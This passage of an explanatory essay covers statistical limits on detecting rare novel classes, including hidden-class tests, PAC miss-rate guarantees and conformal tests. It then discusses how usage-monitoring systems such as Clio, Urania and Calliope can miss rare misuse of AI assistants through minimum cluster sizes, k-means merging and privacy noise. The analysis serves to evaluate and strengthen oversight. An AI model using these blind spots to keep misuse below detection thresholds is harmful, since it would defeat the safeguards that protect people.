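| 10 | 26% | 6.4% |
| 29 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

One miss raises the number of runs needed to support a 10% limit on the miss rate from 29 to 46. A few failed runs are also inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues ran each share five times, so even if AdapVAE missed the fives in every run at the 1% share, its true chance of finding them could be as high as 45%.

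### Do hidden classes stand in for unfamiliar ones?

More runs with the same hidden class improve the estimate for that class only. AdapVAE recovered nearly all the fours but only about three quarters of the fives in the same paired test, so a detection curve for fours would not reliably predict how well it detects fives. If researchers hide ten different classes and the detector reliably finds all ten, up to 26% of classes like them could still be undetectable. To lower that figure, researchers would have to test more classes rather than add runs for the same ten.

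Even that calculation assumes that the next new class will be like the hidden ones, which is doubtful. Researchers can only hide classes that somebody has already noticed and labelled, and people probably notice distinctive classes first. The hidden class may also have been in a general-purpose encoder's original training data, even if researchers excluded it from the later stages. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* that any labelled novel examples may behave differently from the ones a detector needs to find.

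The test is still worth running, because a failure is easier to interpret than a success. If a detector can't find a hidden class of ordinary difficulty at a 2% share, there is little reason to trust it when it reports no new class at that share. Passing the test shows that it can find some classes that small. Hiding classes that closely resemble known ones, such as fives among threes, makes the test more demanding, and the worst result across classes is a safer guide than the average.

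### A guarantee on the fraction missed

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee instead of a test on hidden classes. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) developed a method with a guaranteed limit on the fraction of novel examples a detector misses. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning it holds with high probability and up to a small margin of error.

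Their method needs a clean sample that contains only known classes and an unlabelled mixed sample in which a known share of the examples is novel. Any detector that gives each example a novelty score will do. Let F(x) be the fraction of a group that scores x or lower. The mixed sample combines known and novel examples, so its F is a weighted average of theirs, and rearranging that average gives the F of the novel examples alone:

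F_novel(x) = (F_mixed(x) − (1 − share) × F_clean(x)) ÷ share

Suppose novel examples make up 1% of the mixed sample, and 95% of the clean sample and 94.2% of the mixed sample score below some threshold. Then F_novel is (0.942 − 0.99 × 0.95) ÷ 0.01, or 15%, so a detector that flagged everything above the threshold would miss 15% of the novel examples. This calculation requires no labels for the novel examples. The method then picks the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate within a chosen target.

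The estimate is unreliable when the share is small, because it is calculated by dividing by the share. With 10,000 examples in each sample, chance alone shifts the fraction's numerator by about 0.3 percentage points. Dividing by a share of 1% turns this into an error of about 32 points in the estimated miss rate, so the estimate of 15% is almost worthless. At a share of 10%, the error would be about 4 points.

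The theorem gives a sample size that is enough to control this error. If each sample has n examples, the true miss rate exceeds the target by at most e, with probability at least 1 − r, as long as

n > ½ × ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − r))) × ((2 − s) ÷ (s × e))²

where s is the share. Take a target miss rate of 5%, a margin e of 5 points and a failure risk r of 5%, which together promise that the detector catches at least 90% of novel examples.

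| Share | Examples needed in each sample | Novel examples in the mixed sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71,000 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 | 32,000 |
| 5% | 1.3 million | 66,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million | 346,000 |

Going from a 10% share to a 1% share multiplies the required sample size by (199 ÷ 19)², or about 110. The sample must then contain about eleven times as many novel examples, so it isn't enough to collect data until the 1% class has as many examples as the 10% class needed. With 10,000 images in each sample, as in the digit stream, this guarantee would apply only to a class with a share of at least 46%.

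These sizes are sufficient but not always necessary. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that the theorem's sample sizes were considerably larger than the observed results required, although the gap narrowed for larger samples. They repeated each setting 100 times, with shares from 1% to 50% and samples of 100 to 10,000 examples. Recall often fell short of the 95% target when the share and the samples were small, and generally reached it when they were larger.

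The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A detector that can't tell novel examples from familiar ones can still catch 95% of the novel ones by flagging 95% of all examples. On six standard datasets, the fraction of familiar examples flagged ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and the share. A guaranteed detector with a high false-alarm rate never reports "nothing new", and someone has to check the examples it flags.

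### Where does the share come from?

In a live stream, the share of novel examples is unknown. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the share is enough, provided that novel examples don't tend to score lower than familiar ones. The required sample size then depends on the limit instead of the true share, so it seems that 315,000 examples per sample, the number required for a limit of 10%, would also be enough for a class that makes up 1% of the stream.

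The guarantee does hold in that case, but false alarms increase. When the true share is 1% and the assumed limit is 10%, the formula treats nine familiar examples as novel for every truly novel one. To keep the miss rate for this mixture at 5%, the threshold must flag at least 94% of all familiar examples. In tests on the six datasets, even overestimating the share by up to one percentage point increased the false-alarm rate by as much as 25 points, while recall rose by less than 5.

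The data can't give a useful upper limit on the share of novel examples without further assumptions. If a mixed sample has exactly the same scores as a clean one, the simplest explanation is that it contains nothing new, but it could also be 30% novel if the novel examples score like familiar ones. Methods for estimating the share therefore look for the smallest share that could explain the data, or assume that the new class differs clearly from the known ones. Liu and colleagues compared nine such estimators at shares of 10%, 20% and 40%, and most became more accurate as samples grew. Even if the smallest possible share is zero, the sample may still contain a new class that the scores can't separate from the known ones.

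They also assume that future novel examples will come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. They consider this assumption reasonable for a survey of insect species but inappropriate where an adversary chooses the inputs.

### A guarantee on false flags

Conformal novelty tests control the opposite error. They limit how many of the flagged examples are actually familiar, and they need only a sample of familiar data. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) introduced this use of the method, and *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) describes the standard version. It splits the familiar data in two, uses one part to train a novelty score, and keeps the other as a calibration set. Each new example gets a p-value:

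p = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least as high) ÷ (calibration size + 1)

A five that scores higher than all 999 calibration examples has a p-value of 1 in 1,000, the lowest possible with that many examples.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then decides which examples to flag. For N new examples, it finds the largest number k such that at least k of the p-values are no greater than

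level × k ÷ N

and flags those examples. The level is the false-discovery rate that the user will accept, such as 0.1 if one flag in ten may be wrong on average. Marandon and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any scoring method that treats the calibration and test examples alike, as long as the familiar examples in the two sets are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift breaks this condition. If people start writing open-topped fours after someone collects the calibration set, the test may flag those fours.

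The size of the calibration set limits how rare a class the test can find. To flag k examples, the smallest possible p-value, about 1 ÷ calibration size, must be no greater than level × k ÷ N. If the test is to flag all the novel examples and little else, k ÷ N is roughly their share, so

calibration size ≥ 1 ÷ (level × share)

At a level of 0.1 and a share of 1%, this requirement is 1,000 examples. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) derives the general form, N ÷ (level × k), where k is the number of novel examples that stand out enough to detect. If only half the novel examples stand out, the requirement doubles to 2,000. If only one in 10,000 of the N examples is novel and stands out, it rises to 100,000.

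If the calibration set is too small, the test can flag nothing, however strange the new class looks. Suppose 10,000 images include 100 fives that all score higher than every familiar image, but the calibration set has only 500 examples. The lowest possible p-value is then 1 in 501, and the test would need 200 images with that value before it could flag any. Typically only about 120 images would have it, the 100 fives and about 20 familiar images, so the test would flag nothing in more than 99% of runs. The false-discovery guarantee would still hold, because a test that flags nothing makes no false discoveries.

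Meeting the minimum doesn't ensure good recall either. In a simulation, *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) placed ten novel items among 200. For that 5% share, the formula gives a minimum of 200 calibration examples at a level of 0.1. The best conformal method found about 41% of the novel items with 1,000 reference examples and 52% with 2,000. The paper's own tests found 65% and 67%, but they rely on a model of how familiar data are distributed, which would be hard to specify for images.

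Marandon and colleagues try to improve recall by also learning from the new data. Their method, AdaDetect, trains a classifier to distinguish one part of the familiar sample from a pool of the rest of that sample and all the new data. Only the pool contains novel examples, such as 9s in a test where the familiar digit was 4, so whatever the classifier learns to pick out should be novel. This approach also weakens as the novel share falls, because a few novel examples give the classifier little to learn from.

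*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) emphasises that the limit on false discoveries applies to the average over many possible datasets. In a single run, the fraction of wrong flags can be well above 10%.

Both kinds of guarantee apply to individual examples, and neither requires the flagged examples to resemble each other. Liu and colleagues deliberately simulated novel examples of many different kinds. A method could therefore satisfy either guarantee and still leave the fives scattered among smudges, with no cluster to inspect.

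### Looking for new uses of AI systems

Companies that run AI assistants face this problem on a large scale. People use the assistants for purposes that nobody listed in advance, including harmful ones, and there are far too many conversations for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic for clustering conversations with its assistant, Claude. The system uses a language model to summarise each conversation, turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means. A language model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

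To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. Like the floors in buffer methods, this minimum is a count, so whether a rare use is kept depends partly on the sample size. A use that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations would supply about ten in a sample of 100,000, which is too few to keep, but about 100 in a sample of a million.

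Anthropic drops these minimum sizes when it uses Clio to look for violations of its rules, and lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results. But k-means can still merge a small group into a larger one. If ten unusual conversations end up in a cluster of 150, the description will probably be about the other 140. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can group rare topics poorly and that a broad label can obscure an important subtopic.

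In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right high-level category. This is good evidence that Clio describes common uses accurately, but weak evidence that it does the same for rare ones. Misplacing every conversation on a topic that made up 1% of the test set would account for only one of the six percentage points Clio lost.

The published successes involve large patterns. Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on one topic, and another in which many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. No single keyword request broke the rules, so judging each conversation separately would have given no reason to flag them. Anthropic reviewed the accounts, concluded that both groups were coordinated, and removed them.

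Narrowing the sample first can make a rare pattern easier to find. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio only on those. Suppose a million conversations include 100 of some harmful kind, a share of 0.01%. If a filter keeps 20,000 conversations, including all 100, the share rises to 0.5%. The filter helps only if somebody has guessed roughly where the harm will be, so this approach is less able to find entirely unexpected uses.

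### Stronger privacy and rarer patterns

Later systems offer formal privacy guarantees, which limit what they can reveal about small groups. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built *Urania*, which resembles Clio but satisfies differential privacy. Under this standard, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any output only slightly. Urania adds random noise to the size of each cluster and skips any whose noisy size is below a threshold. It describes the remaining clusters using keywords from a prepared list, again adding noise to the counts.

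Differential privacy limits how well any system of this kind can detect a small group. Apart from a second, tiny allowance in the definition, adding m conversations can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^(mε), where ε is the privacy setting. With ε at 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, adding five conversations can raise the chance of an alert to at most 8.2%. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that such a group existed would lower that only to about 19% after seeing no alert. With ε at 1, the rule sets no practical limit on detecting the same five conversations, though the size threshold may still remove them.

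*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, uses language models instead of embeddings and k-means. A language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each document. The system counts the keywords and gives the most frequent ones to a language model, which proposes a list of topics. A language model then assigns each summary to one of the topics or to none, and the process repeats within each group.

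A rare use therefore can't influence the topics unless its keywords are on the list. The private version makes this harder because it removes any keyword whose noisy count is too low. If no keywords survive, the language model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The resulting list may look sensible and complete, but it can't include a use that the model wouldn't propose from that knowledge alone. The repeated passes partly make up for this, because the system also searches for topics among the documents that didn't fit any existing topic. A rare use makes up a larger share of those documents than of the whole collection, much as the fives make up a larger share of a buffer than of the stream.

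Cohen and colleagues report that Calliope matched the known categories in their test datasets better than Urania did, especially under strict privacy. They measured this with normalised mutual information and the adjusted Rand index, which barely fall when a model misses a class that makes up 1% of the data. They also argue that dropping small clusters isn't enough to protect privacy. A minimum cluster size can therefore hide rare uses from analysts without fully protecting the people whose conversations remain.

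### One layer among several

Deliberate misuse can be rare, or so dispersed that it never forms a noticeable group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They recommend using it alongside other methods, and they treat its clusters as leads for people to investigate and don't penalize anyone automatically.

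Clustering is useful alongside other safeguards because it fails in different circumstances. It can find harms that nobody anticipated, but it needs many similar conversations to do so, whereas a classifier trained to recognise a particular harm can catch a single conversation. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's classifiers, which often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content and wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

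A report of nothing new can be more informative when it comes from two safeguards. Suppose each has a 50% chance of detecting a new kind of misuse and a 5% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. If neither raises an alarm, a 20% estimated probability that the misuse is present falls to 6.5%, compared with 11.6% for one safeguard alone. Independence is a strong assumption because Clio's summaries and many classifiers both depend on language models, and a conversation that causes an error in one model may well cause an error in another.

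The main argument against relying on clustering is that a report of nothing new is easy to over-interpret. A map with thousands of labelled clusters looks thorough, so a reader may take the absence of a worrying label as evidence that there is no worrying use. That may be reasonable for a use that makes up several percent of conversations, but for one that makes up 0.01%, the chance of an alert could be close to the false-alarm rate. In that case, the absence of a label would be very weak evidence that the use is absent.

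Companies could measure that chance directly. Anthropic already generates synthetic conversations to check Clio, and it could insert 10, 50 or 200 of them on an undisclosed topic into an ordinary sample. The analysts who read the clusters shouldn't know which samples contain inserted conversations, because the test is whether they would notice them.
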